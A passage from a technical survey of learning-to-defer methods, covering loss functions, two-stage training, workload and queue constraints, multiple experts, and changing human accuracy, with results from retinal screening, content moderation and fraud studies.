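This loss adds the two outputs inside one logarithm. On the case that the network deferred with p_defer at 0.99 and p_y at 0.01, the loss is zero instead of 4.6. When the human is right, the network can either classify the case correctly or defer it without penalty. However, the loss is no longer convex, so training can get stuck in a poor solution, although this did not happen in the perfectly solvable simulations.

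Both methods came close to zero error on that data. Mozannar and colleagues then added noise, so that even the best pair would err on 7.5% of cases. With the noise, the exact method erred on 11.2% of cases, the new loss on 17.8% and the best older method on 21.4%. On CIFAR-10, with a small network and a human who was perfect on k of the classes, the new loss beat the runner-up by 0.8 points on average. On real people's answers, it was only about as good as the best older method for each task.

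### Work since 2024

Mozannar and colleagues could not tell whether their loss was also consistent in the ordinary sense. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) proves that it is and introduces a wider family of losses with both properties. The paper also compares losses on three data sets that contain real people's answers.

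| Training loss | Photographs (CIFAR-10H) | Hate speech | Reoffending (COMPAS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, 2020 | 96.3% | 91.6% | 66.3% |
| One-vs-all, 2022 | 96.3% | 92.2% | 66.3% |
| Realizable-consistent, 2023 | 96.6% | 91.8% | 66.0% |
| One of the new family, 2024 | 96.8% | 92.2% | 66.2% |

The figures are averages of three runs, and most of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. The COMPAS test set has only about 200 defendants, so one correct answer changes accuracy by about half a point. The choice of loss had a much clearer effect on coverage, the share of cases the model kept. On CIFAR-10H, coverage ranged from 64% with the additive loss to 77% with the new family. A designer who has to pay for the human's time may care more about this difference in coverage than about half a point of accuracy.

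*Exploiting Human-AI Dependence for Learning to Defer* (Wei, Cao and Feng, 2024) argues that the usual statement of the optimal rule ignores whether the human and the model make their errors on the same cases. It restates the rule to include this dependence and derives a new consistent loss, which did better than earlier ones in the paper's experiments. The dependence cannot change which choice is best for a given x, because the system uses only one answer, whose accuracy is either H(x) or M(x). But the accuracy gap is easier to detect when the two make errors on the same cases, so a loss that accounts for the overlap may need less data to learn the same rule.

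By 2026, researchers were questioning whether to treat deferral as an extra class at all. With several people, each gets a separate output, and the denominator 1 + H(x) becomes 1 plus the sum of everyone's accuracy. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, found that this brings the class outputs so close together that adding competent people can make the system less accurate. With one person, the denominator never exceeds 2, so the effect is mild.

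*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* proposes giving the classes and the people separate outputs. For one person, its loss is

−log p_y − λ · [t · log u + (1 − t) · log(1 − u)],

where the softmax behind p_y covers only the classes, u is the estimate of H(x), t is 1 if the human was right and 0 if not, and λ sets the balance. The first part trains an ordinary classifier and the second trains an ordinary correctness model. These are the two ingredients of the confidence score method, now able to share the layers of one network.

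This design avoids the calibration problem, but it also gives up the specialisation that joint training was meant to provide, because the classifier's part of the loss is the same whether or not the human was right. In the two-group example, a straight-line model trained this way would learn the compromise line again. The design's good results therefore suggest that, for flexible networks, shared features and a well-behaved loss matter more than training the model to specialise in the cases the human gets wrong.

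### If the human leaves

A specialised model does poorly on the cases the human handles well. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that it may have a high error rate over a large part of the data. In the invented two-group example, the specialised system gets every case right when the human is available. When no human is available, the model gets half of the majority group wrong, while the compromise line would get only a quarter wrong.

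Specialising can still be better on average over time. If the human is away for a fraction a of the time, the specialised system gets 1,000 − 300a cases right and the compromise gets 900 − 150a, so the compromise is better only if the human is away more than two-thirds of the time. But patients who arrive while the human is away are more likely to be misjudged by the specialised system, which then gets 700 cases right to the compromise's 750. The model's confidence may not reveal these errors, because with α = 0, training never rewards the correct class on cases that the human gets right, so the class outputs there can be arbitrary.

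The most extreme evidence comes from *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, which reports how accurate each model is without its humans. In a test on CIFAR-10H with five human answers per image, a system trained with one loss was right 94.8% of the time, but its model alone was right on only 6% of images, which is worse than guessing. Monitoring only the system's accuracy would not have revealed how poor the model was.

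That loss rewards the total output on the correct class and on every person who was right, without distinguishing among them. For a single person, it has the same formula as a loss that Mao, Mohri and Zhong tested on CIFAR-10H, where the model kept 77% of the images and was right on 98% of those. So the formula doesn't always cause the collapse, and having several people to fall back on probably made it more likely. Under the other losses in the five-answer test, the model alone scored about 89%, the same as an ordinary classifier. But those models all used a network that the researchers had already trained and frozen, which limited how much the losses could reduce accuracy.

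The damage was greater when the researchers trained the whole network on CIFAR-10 with simulated people whose skills overlapped. An ordinary classifier scored 91%. With eight people, the model scored 90% using the additive loss and 83% using a multi-person version of Cao and colleagues' loss. With 32 people, it scored 87% and 68%, respectively.

A partial remedy is to mix the realizable-consistent loss with an ordinary classification loss over all cases. Mozannar and colleagues offer this option and tune the mixture on validation data. The model then still learns from the deferred cases, which also helps when data are scarce. However, training with the mixed loss is no longer guaranteed to find a perfect pair, so the designer has to adjust the cutoff for deferral afterwards.

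Training can also include cases where the human is unavailable. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* defines a loss that takes the list of available people as part of each case and ignores the outputs for everyone else. When nobody is available, the loss counts only the model's own errors. If absences are common enough in the training data, the model has to learn the cases the human usually handles too. A simpler precaution is to keep an ordinary model in reserve and switch to it when the human is away. In the two-group example, that gives 1,000 correct answers on days when the human is available and 750 on days when the human is away, but it requires maintaining two models.

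### Keeping the model fixed

Two-stage methods avoid the problem by training the model as if no human existed and fitting the deferral rule afterwards. The original model remains intact if the human leaves, and only the rule needs retraining if another person takes over. These methods may also be the only option when a company buys a model it cannot alter. Mao, Mohri and colleagues developed surrogate losses for the second stage and proved that minimising them leads to the best rule for the fixed model. *A Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer Approach for Multi-Task Learning* (2024) extends such guarantees to tasks that require both choosing a class and estimating a number.

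The best rule for a fixed model can be worse than the best pair of model and rule. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) proves that, for any type of model and rule, there is a population and a human for which two-stage training loses at least 1/d in accuracy, where d is the model type's VC dimension, the largest number of cases that it can label in every possible way. A linear model with ten features has a VC dimension of 11, so the loss can be at least nine percentage points. For a large neural network, 1/d is close to zero. The paper concludes that the advantage of joint training shrinks as the model becomes richer than the rule.

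Experiments with neural networks fit that conclusion. In the CIFAR-10H experiment where some human answers were missing, Mozannar and Sontag's two-step method came within 0.3 points of training everything together. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* compared training schedules for its own loss on small pictures of clothing. With separate networks for the classifier and the human-accuracy estimates, training in one stage or two changed average accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Sharing one network between them added about 0.4 points. That loss never specialises the classifier, so the comparison measures the value of shared features rather than of fitting the model to the human.

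Two-stage training has a clear advantage when each handover has a fixed cost. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that adding this cost to the joint losses makes the classifier worse. The cost enters the additive loss as a small reward for every class, including the wrong ones. If the human is sure to get a case wrong and its correct class is certain, the ideal output is (1 + c)/(1 + Kc) for the correct class and c/(1 + Kc) for each wrong one, where K is the number of classes and c is the cost. With 100 classes and a cost of 0.1, these outputs are 0.10 and 0.009; without the cost, they would be 1 and 0. A network learning from limited data can easily confuse outputs this close together.

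Narasimhan and colleagues therefore train the classifier and the estimate of human accuracy with the cost set to zero. The system then defers when it estimates that the human's accuracy exceeds the classifier's by at least the cost, c. If the human's time becomes more expensive, the designer can change c without retraining. In another version, they freeze the classifier and train only the deferral output, with the cost included in its loss.

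Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) also leave the model unchanged, but they start from the data. They imagine reweighting the cases until the model would do well on them, then do the same for the human. The ratio of a case's two weights shows whether it suits the model or the human better, and the system defers when that ratio crosses a threshold. One version of this method reduces to Chow's rule, which ignores the human's accuracy, while another takes it into account.

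## Sharing out limited human time among people with different strengths

In the four-region example, the optimal rule defers 400 of the 1,000 cases to the human. If the human has time for only 200, the designer should defer the 200 with the largest accuracy gaps. These are all 100 cases in region D, where the gap is 0.15, and 100 of the 300 in region B, where it is 0.12.

| How the 200 slots are filled | Cases deferred | Correct answers |
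|---|---|---|
| Largest accuracy gap | 100 from D, 100 from B | 847 |
| At random | 200 from all regions | about 822 |
| Lowest model confidence | 200 from C | 800 |

Ranking by gap gives 84.7% accuracy and ranking by the model's uncertainty gives 80.0%, which is worse than leaving the human idle.

A limit on slots works like a minimum expected gain for each handover, which the designer adjusts until the number of deferred cases matches the number of slots. With 200 slots the minimum is 0.12, because one more slot would go to another case in region B and add 0.12 correct answers on average. A manager can use this figure to decide whether to pay for more of the human's time. Beyond 400 slots the minimum is zero, and any further slots should stay empty.

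### Second opinions as a use of human time

When a model takes over some cases, the time it frees can also go into examining the remaining ones more thoroughly. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, let human error depend on effort. They write f(x, k) for the human error on case x after k units of effort, which could be k doctors or k minutes, and g(x) for the algorithm's error. The planner chooses a set S of cases for the algorithm and an effort k_x for each case in the remaining set T:

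minimise Σ g(x) over S + Σ f(x, k_x) over T, subject to Σ k_x ≤ B,

where B is the total effort available. Solving this exactly would require knowing how every case responds to every level of effort. Raghu and colleagues therefore give all deferred cases the same amount. If there are N cases and the algorithm's coverage is α, each deferred case gets k = B / ((1 − α)N) units. The *triage score* of a case is then

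τ(x) = f(x, k) − g(x),

and the algorithm takes the αN cases with the highest scores. This score is the accuracy gap with its sign reversed, measured at the effort that the human would actually spend. The planner repeats the calculation for different values of α and keeps the best one.

Extra effort can change whether doctors or the model are more accurate. In region A, one doctor is right 90% of the time and the model 95%, but a majority vote of three doctors would be right 97.2% of the time if their errors were independent. Region A would still be the lowest priority, because three readings there add 0.022 correct answers, or about 0.007 each, compared with 0.12 for a first reading in region B. Doctors also tend to make mistakes on the same cases. On an image that only 40% of doctors get right, a majority of three is right just 35% of the time, so extra opinions there reduce accuracy.

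### The diabetic retinopathy study

Raghu and colleagues tested their method on photographs of the retina. The task was to decide whether a patient had diabetic retinopathy (an eye disease caused by high blood sugar) severe enough to need a specialist. Several doctors graded each test image separately, and a group of doctors then discussed it and settled on a final grade, which served as the correct answer.

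The human error on an image was the share of individual doctors who disagreed with the final grade. The algorithm's error was harder to measure, because it always gives the same answer to the same image and its scores were poorly calibrated. The researchers drew one doctor's grade at random for each image and counted how many of these grades called for a specialist. They then counted the same number of images as the algorithm's referrals, taking those it scored highest, and repeated the process 2,000 times. The algorithm's error on an image was the share of draws in which it was wrong.

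Doctors had a lower error rate than the algorithm on about 5% of the images. Overall, doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the algorithm about 4%, so a hospital comparing only averages would have automated everything. Dividing the images between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. Some of the improvement over full automation came from pooling doctors' opinions. If doctors can give an average of one grade per image, automating 80% of the images leaves five grades for each of the others.

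Raghu and colleagues trained two small networks to predict the triage score for a new image, one estimating the algorithm's error and the other the doctors'. Sorting images by the difference between the two predictions beat both full automation and doctors alone. Sorting by the algorithm's uncertainty also beat both, but by less. Sorting by the true difference did much better than either method, and the researchers concluded that improving triage might help more than further small gains in diagnostic accuracy.

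Part of that shortfall can't be closed, however, because the ideal score, like an oracle router, depends on knowing the answer, in this case the final grade of the image being sorted. Another part may come from the training labels. The network for human error learned to predict whether one half of an image's doctors would disagree with the other, so its labels don't capture mistakes that all the doctors share.

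The researchers also looked for images that could go to the algorithm even if its errors counted far more heavily than a doctor's. The algorithm made no errors on the first 35% of images when they were ranked by its uncertainty, and none on the first 44% when they were ranked by the predicted difference. These figures are averages over three training runs, and the researchers set each cutoff after seeing where the errors began, whereas a hospital would have to set it beforehand. On a second set of images with noisier labels, the algorithm made two errors early in the ranking in one of the three runs, which cut the average error-free share from 24% to 10%.

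### Later tests on retinal photographs

The 2019 figures are for one algorithm of that time, but hospitals still face the same choice. Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, simulated a simple form of triage on 6,904 photographs from a hospital in Seoul. If commercial software found no disease, its answer stood; otherwise, a retina specialist's reading decided. For diabetic retinopathy, specialists had to read only 7% to 8% of the images.

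On average, the three specialists caught 88.4% of diseased images, down from 91.7%. In the published counts, each reader would have missed 15 more diseased images, or about one for every 420 readings saved. Two of the three would also have raised about 21 fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy rose very slightly. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much worse missing the disease is than raising a false alarm. For blocked retinal veins, the same workflow removed 88% of the readings without missing any more cases.

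In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026) used the same photographs and software but had one specialist read every image. A second specialist settled any disagreement between the software and the first specialist. This took 1.02 to 1.11 human readings per image, compared with 2.00 to 2.10 when two specialists read every image and a third settled disagreements. It caught 95.9% to 96.8% of diabetic retinopathy cases, depending on the specialists involved, which was not significantly different from the 97.4% caught by specialists alone. Because the second specialist saw only the images on which the software and the first specialist disagreed, the workflow could not catch disease that both had missed. It recovered only 17 to 20 of the 37 diseased images that the software missed.

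The software's developers had set its threshold to catch 99% of diseased images in other data, but Baek and colleagues found that it caught 93.1% of the retinopathy cases in theirs. A cutoff that is safe at one hospital may therefore not be safe at another. Both studies used readings that specialists had already made, and both had authors employed by the company that makes the software. Neither study estimated the specialists' accuracy on each image, so they test selective automation but not the triage score.

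The choice of specialist mattered more for age-related macular degeneration, another retinal disease. Each of the three specialists found it in between 7.8% and 17.4% of the images. The workflow caught 84.2%, 91.6% or 95.0% of cases, depending on which two specialists worked with the software.

### Choosing among several people

When several people are available and their time is unlimited, the optimal rule picks the largest of M(x), H₁(x), H₂(x) and so on, where each H is one person's accuracy at x. The proof is the same as for one person. If the four-region clinic hired a second doctor who was right on 80% of region C and no better than the first doctor elsewhere, the rule would send that doctor the 200 cases in C. The clinic would get 901 cases right instead of 871, even if the new doctor were less accurate overall than the first.

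Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, built the collection of tweets labelled by online workers that Alves and colleagues later found. The 170 workers judged whether tweets were offensive. Their average accuracy was 77%, but individual accuracy ranged from 38% to 98%. A system that weighted workers' answers differently for each tweet was 85% accurate, compared with 78% for its classifier alone.

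It is less clear that these workers had different strengths. Of the 170 workers, 92 did better on tweets that were not in African-American English, by 8.5 points on average, and 75 did better on tweets that were, by 7.1 points. But each worker labelled only about 43 tweets of each kind. If every worker were equally good at both, chance alone would produce an average difference of about seven points. Workers' overall accuracy varied more than chance can explain, so the data are stronger evidence for choosing better workers than for matching workers to tweets. A simple majority of the roughly ten answers per tweet was right about 87% of the time, slightly more than the system. When Keswani and colleagues limited the number of workers consulted on a tweet, the system needed about 60 of them to match or beat the classifier. They suspected that the system had too few past answers from each worker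 to tell the workers apart.

Training can also favour the same few people too strongly. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) points out that when a small group is the best choice for most cases, a deferral rule may learn to ignore specialists and do barely better than always picking the most frequently chosen person. As a partial remedy, Keswani and colleagues left out individual people's answers at random during training so that the system couldn't depend on any one person. This spreads the work but doesn't guarantee that anyone stays within a daily limit.

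### Workload limits and unequal costs

When each person can take only a limited number of cases, choosing the best person for each case in turn can waste the best people. Suppose two doctors can each see one patient. The first doctor has a 95% chance of diagnosing patient 1 correctly and a 90% chance for patient 2. The second doctor's chances are 90% and 60%. If patient 1 goes to the more accurate doctor, the other doctor has to take patient 2, and the expected number of correct diagnoses is 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55. Swapping the patients raises it to 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80.

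DeCCaF, the method proposed in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, avoids this by assigning a whole batch of cases together, such as a day's work. It has three parts. A classifier estimates the probability of each answer. A single correctness model covers the whole team, taking a person's identity as an input along with the case's features. An optimiser then chooses the assignment that maximises

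Σ P(correct | case i, decision-maker j) · A_ij,

where A_ij is 1 if decision-maker j gets case i and 0 otherwise. Every case must go to exactly one decision-maker, and each person must get a set number of cases or, in another version, no more than a maximum. The limits enter only at this last step, so a manager can change them every day without retraining anything. The researchers used a free solver from Google and saw no significant improvement from running it for more than a minute.

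The shared correctness model also needs less data. Many methods for several experts need everyone's answer to every training case, which hardly any workplace has. DeCCaF needs only one person's answer per case, because the model can learn what makes a case difficult from the whole team's answers and then adjust for each person.

DeCCaF weights each training case by the cost of getting it wrong. In its main fraud-detection setting, wrongly rejecting an honest customer costs 0.057 times as much as accepting a fraudster, so one missed fraud counts as much as about 18 false alarms. This weighting gives the right choice for a single case, but the optimiser's formula leaves out how much is at stake in each case. An application with a 50% chance of fraud has about eight times as much at stake as one with a 1% chance, so an analyst's limited time is more valuable on the first. Multiplying each term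 by the case's expected cost would correct this.

The researchers tested DeCCaF on artificial bank-account applications modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and a classifier and nine simulated analysts each handled a share of the alerts. Each analyst had a history of about 2,900 decisions. The table shows the average cost per 100 alerts, counting a missed fraud as 1.

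| Honest applications flagged | Cost of a false alarm | Reject every alert | Classifier only | Random assignment | Separate models | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.79 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 23.95 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 5.27 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
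| 15% | 0.285 | 26.36 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

The "separate models" method trains one correctness model per analyst and sends each alert to the most promising analyst who still has capacity. DeCCaF was significantly better than this in five of the six scenarios. In the first row it was no better than random assignment.

DeCCaF differs from the separate models in using a shared correctness model and assigning alerts jointly, and the experiment changed both at once. The researchers credit the shared model for the improvement. But the two kinds of correctness model ranked analysts' right and wrong decisions about equally well, and when false alarms were costliest, the separate models were better calibrated, yet DeCCaF still had the lower cost. This suggests that much of the gain came from the joint assignment. The classifier also received only about a tenth of the alerts, the same share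 as each analyst, so the experiment tests how to divide work within a team, not how much to automate.

Such a system could be unfair to its best analysts. If it sends them the hardest cases, their measured accuracy will fall, and their employer may judge them by it. DeCCaF's developers suggest regularly giving everyone some randomly chosen cases and evaluating people on those.

### Adding and removing people without retraining

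Most learned deferral rules need retraining when staff change. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, built a system that doesn't. It uses *conformal prediction*, which turns a model's output into a set of plausible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has one answer, the system gives it. If the set is, say, "cat or dog", the system looks up how well each person has told cats from dogs and defers to whoever did best. Adding a person means adding a short record of their past answers.

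On CIFAR-10H, this system reached 99.2% to 99.5% accuracy with three models, compared with about 99.6% for the best learned rule. It used 1,500 answers per person instead of 50,000 and deferred 49% to 64% of the images, while the learned rules deferred all of them. On photographs of skin lesions, with simulated experts, it was slightly more accurate than the learned rules with two of the three models. But it took up far more human time there, deferring 32% to 39% of the images, compared with 7% to 15% for the strongest learned rule. Bary and colleagues attribute this difference in deferral to that rule's extra training, which also improved its classifier. They estimate that a learned rule would need between 11,000 and 26,000 answers per person to be reliably more accurate than their system on CIFAR-10H.

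The system uses human accuracy only to choose *whom* to ask. Whether to ask depends on the model's uncertainty alone, so the system would still defer region C of the four-region example even if nobody on the team were more accurate than the model there. The score for choosing people also ignores past answers outside the plausible set, so someone who often mistakes cats for frogs does not get a lower score when the set is "cat or dog". The system could also send every difficult case to the same person.

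Collecting human answers for training also takes human time. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) presents a method for choosing which experts to ask about which training cases. The method matches the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% of the queries.

### Queues of busy experts

Ranking works when all the cases are available at once. A platform has to act on each post as it arrives, and a post sent for review may wait behind others. Lykouris and Weng (2024) included this congestion in their model in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*. Earlier work on learning to defer had usually assumed a fixed penalty per handover and an immediate answer. In their model, moderators' capacity varies over time, and the moderators' reviews also train the algorithm, so a backlog delays its learning as well as the decisions.

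*To Defer or Not to Defer?* works out the optimal rule for a language model backed by a queue of experts. The rule defers a query when the expected cost of the model's error exceeds the cost of adding one more query to the queue. In the paper's main experiments, an error costs 1, a review costs 0.25, and each waiting query costs 0.03 per round. The experts have a 35% chance of finishing a query in any round. For the last query of a run, with b others already waiting, the expected wait is (b + 1)/0.35 − 1 rounds, so deferring costs

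0.25 + 0.03 · [(b + 1)/0.35 − 1].

With an empty queue, this is 0.31, and the rule defers if the model's accuracy is below 69%. The threshold falls to 44% with three queries waiting and to 9% with seven. Earlier in the run, a deferral can also delay later queries, which makes deferring less worthwhile.

The model's accuracy is unknown at the start and can be learned only from queries that the experts have finished. The paper's algorithm therefore treats accuracy as low at each level of confidence until reviews show otherwise. If it used a plain average, a few lucky answers could permanently end deferral at some level. On a set of medical questions, where the model's confidence was almost uninformative, a policy that took the confidence at face value fell short of the best possible policy by 20 to 65 times as much as the algorithm's best version did. On mathematics questions, where confidence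 was more informative, the same policy was competitive with the basic version of the algorithm.

The analysis assumes that experts are always right, so the rule depends only on the model's accuracy and the length of the queue. For experts who make mistakes, the natural extension is to compare the penalty for joining the queue with the accuracy gap. In the four-region example, if a short queue set the penalty for each handover at 0.05, the model should defer in regions B and D. If a longer queue raised the penalty to 0.13, the model should defer only in D, and above 0.15 it should answer everything until the backlog cleared.

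## When human accuracy changes with time, workload and case mix

The rules so far use a fixed H(x) for each region, and a system may rely on one estimate of it for months. In that time the person may tire or improve with practice, and the system will change which cases they see. They may also work differently because they know the model deferred the case to them.

### Fatigue and drift

Radar operators detect fewer enemy ships and aircraft the longer they watch a screen, a decline psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. The review *Fatigue in radiology* (2019) notes that reading medical images is a similar task, but that radiologists' expertise and the importance of their work may limit the comparison.

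*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms in workshops. The radiologists correctly cleared 82.74% of the normal cases between 8 and 10 a.m., but 71.70% between 10 a.m. and noon. The rate rose to 81.39% in mid-afternoon and fell to 73.95% in the late afternoon, so tiredness that simply builds up over the day can't explain the pattern. The study found no significant effect on how many lesions the radiologists detected. A third of the cases were malignant, so if detection held steady, the late-morning drop would lower overall accuracy by about 7 percentage points. In ordinary screening, where almost every woman is healthy, the same drop would lower overall accuracy by about 11 points.

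Studies of routine mammogram readings differ on how radiologists' judgments change as they work. The medical news outlet The Hospitalist describes a study of 97,671 screening mammograms read by 18 radiologists. RSNA, a radiologists' society, reports in *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* that the odds of calling a patient back for more tests rose with every hour of the day. But Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, analysed 2.9 million Norwegian screen readings by their position in a batch and found fewer true and false positives later in the batch. Radiologists may therefore become more likely to suspect disease as the day goes on, but less likely to as they work through a batch.

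Other effects are small or absent. *The "Hungry Judge" Effect on Prostate MRI Reporting* (Becker, Woo and colleagues, 2024) found that suspicion scores in 35,004 reports rose by 0.005 points per hour on a five-point scale, or 0.05 points between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection* (2023) found no significant effect of the time of day overall, although its *Correction* states that trainees made more errors on night shifts. A designer therefore can't assume that a fatigue curve from another hospital or another kind of image will apply.

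### A different mix of cases

Deferral changes which cases people see, so their average accuracy can change even if their skill does not. In the four-region example, H(x) is fixed, and the human is right on 83.1% of all 1,000 cases. If the system hands over only regions C and D, the human is right on 195 of 300, or 65%. If it hands over only B and D, the human is right on 361 of 400, or about 90%.

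For the same reason, accuracy measured on all cases can be a poor guide to accuracy on the deferred ones. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, built a system to find animals in photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. On the data they used to tune it, individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%. The system deferred the photographs on which the model was unsure, about 1% of the total. When new participants judged 80 of these with no message about the model, they were right only 58.4% of the time.

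Part of that drop may come from the participants, because the researchers recruited them online, while the 96.1% comes from volunteers on a wildlife project. The researchers also chose the 80 photographs so that the model was right on exactly half, compared with 57.7% of all deferred photographs. Reweighting the sample to match would raise human accuracy by only about a point.

A new mix of cases can also change H(x) itself. Suppose a doctor recognises 70% of sick patients and 95% of healthy ones, and 10% of the patients in some region are sick. The doctor's accuracy in that region is then 92.5%. If another clinic starts referring its difficult patients and the share of sick patients rises to 40%, H(x) falls to 85% although the doctor's skill hasn't changed. A model that recognises 90% of both groups stays at 90%. The doctor goes from being 2.5 points more accurate than the model to 5 points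 less accurate, but the old rule still defers these cases to the doctor.

### Knowing that the model deferred

Most evaluations of deferral systems combine the model's answers with answers that people gave while working alone, which assumes that people answer deferred cases as if there were no model. Bondi and colleagues tested this assumption with 198 participants, who each judged all 80 photographs: 20 with no message, 20 with a message that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both. The researchers varied which photographs came with which message.

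Telling participants that the model had deferred, without showing its prediction, raised their accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9%. The researchers suggest that people took the message to mean the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder, but the researchers didn't measure how long anyone spent. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy, mainly because it misled people when the model was wrong. The researchers don't expect these particular results to hold for other tasks or for people with more expertise.

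In a medical experiment, telling clinicians that an AI was deferring to them had a harmful effect. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for hospital patients who were short of breath and could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For 125 clinicians, the AI always gave a score for each disease. For the other 134, it withheld all its wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" instead.

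For diseases on which the AI was likely to mislead, clinicians working alone made the right treatment decision 62% of the time. Seeing the AI's predictions reduced this to 50%, and withholding them restored part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who saw the deferral message left significantly more diseases untreated than clinicians working alone, even though everyone in that group had first confirmed that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the disease. The effect was strongest among clinicians who had never used AI in their practice.

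The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness during the survey could have contributed to the difference. The AI also continued to display its other predictions for the same patient, whereas a simple deferral system shows the human none. Even so, the two experiments show that H(x) can depend on the wording of the handover. A designer should measure H(x) with the same screen and message that people will see in practice, and count missed diseases and false alarms separately.

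### The time-dependent rule

If human accuracy changes over time, H(x) becomes H(x, t), the probability that the human is right about a case with features x at time t. Mou and colleagues show that the best rule is then

r*(x, t) = 1 if H(x, t) ≥ M(x), and r*(x, t) = 0 otherwise.

The earlier proof applies to each moment separately. M(x) has no t because the task and the model are assumed to stay the same.

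Tracking changes in the human's accuracy over time helps only if they change whether the human or the model is more accurate in some region. Suppose that late in a shift the human in the four-region example loses 5 points of accuracy in every region. The human is still better than the model in B and D, so the fixed rule remains optimal. After a loss of 13 points, the human is slightly worse than the model in B, and switching to the new best rule adds three correct answers per 1,000 cases. After a loss of 25 points, the fixed rule yields 771 correct answers per 1,000 cases, while a time-dependent rule would defer nothing and yield 820.

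### Learning from recent answers

Mou and colleagues' proposed system uses a *recurrent neural network*, which reads cases in order and carries a numerical memory from each one to the next. For each case, the network receives the case's features, its own memory and whether the human's last checked answer was right, then produces the score for deferring. Training minimizes Mozannar and Sontag's additive loss, summed over all time steps.

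During training, the network receives the human's result at every step, because the researchers simulate the humans and can generate an answer to every case. In use, the network receives new results only from deferred cases, the only ones the human answers. While the model handles cases itself, the network keeps receiving the last known result.

The researchers also tested a simpler version that has no memory and uses a separate deferral output for each time step. They compared both versions with ordinary learning to defer, which ignores time.

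| Task and simulated human | Ordinary deferral | Separate output per step | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, collapses late in the session | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| Photographs, lapses and recovers | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| Photographs, improves and then declines | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| Tweets, steady decline | 90.7% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Tweets, warm-up and then fatigue | 91.1% | 92.4% | 92.5% |
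| Tweets, improvement with practice | 93.0% | 93.4% | 93.9% |
| Chest X-rays, general radiology | 0.792 | 0.837 | 0.836 |
| Chest X-rays, emergency department | 0.774 | 0.807 | 0.806 |

The percentages are the system's accuracy. The X-ray figures are AUROCs, averaged over 14 findings, from systems trained separately for each weekday.

All of these results rest on simulated drift. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, the simulated humans followed the accuracy curves of three real CIFAR-10H workers. Changes that large are rare. Only 18 of the 2,571 workers lost more than 10 points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their sessions, and nine of those 18 had failed the attention checks. For the tweets, which the system had to sort into hate speech, merely offensive posts and neither, the curves were invented.

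The chest X-rays come from CheXpert, a collection from Stanford Hospital. The drift in the simulated radiologist's accuracy is based on a study of how closely trainees' draft reports matched the final versions over the working week. When Mou and colleagues scaled this pattern to the accuracy of real radiologists, it was too weak to change the deferral decisions, so they amplified it until the simulated radiologist's accuracy ranged from about 50% to 100%. They describe the result as a stress test. With drift of a realistic size, a time-dependent rule would have gained little or nothing.

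The researchers also replayed the three workers' actual answers, 200 from each. The recurrent network beat ordinary deferral by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the smallest gain could be chance. This shows that the method still works when a person's errors depend on the picture as well as the time. The replay didn't test whether drift repeats between sessions, because the training curves came from the same 200 answers.

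### Late and missing feedback

On the photographs, the recurrent network lost at most 0.36 points when it received no feedback about the human, and it kept most of its lead over ordinary deferral. It had learned when each simulated worker would do badly.

For the worker whose accuracy collapsed late, delivering results only every ten steps reduced the benefit of feedback from 0.36 to 0.15 points. Reversing 30% of the results at random reduced it to 0.27, and revealing only a quarter of them reduced it to 0.25. Delayed feedback therefore seems worse than wrong or missing feedback, which makes sense when the human's accuracy is changing, but these differences are small compared with the variation between training runs.

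Feedback is more useful when the human departs from the usual pattern. When Mou and colleagues lowered the same worker's accuracy by 15 points for five steps, feedback helped by 0.58 points during the dip. But when sessions ran ten steps longer than in training and the third worker's accuracy fell by 10 points in those extra steps, the network did 1.6 points worse than ordinary deferral, even with feedback. The version with separate outputs reused its last output and stayed slightly ahead of ordinary deferral.

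### When deferral itself causes fatigue

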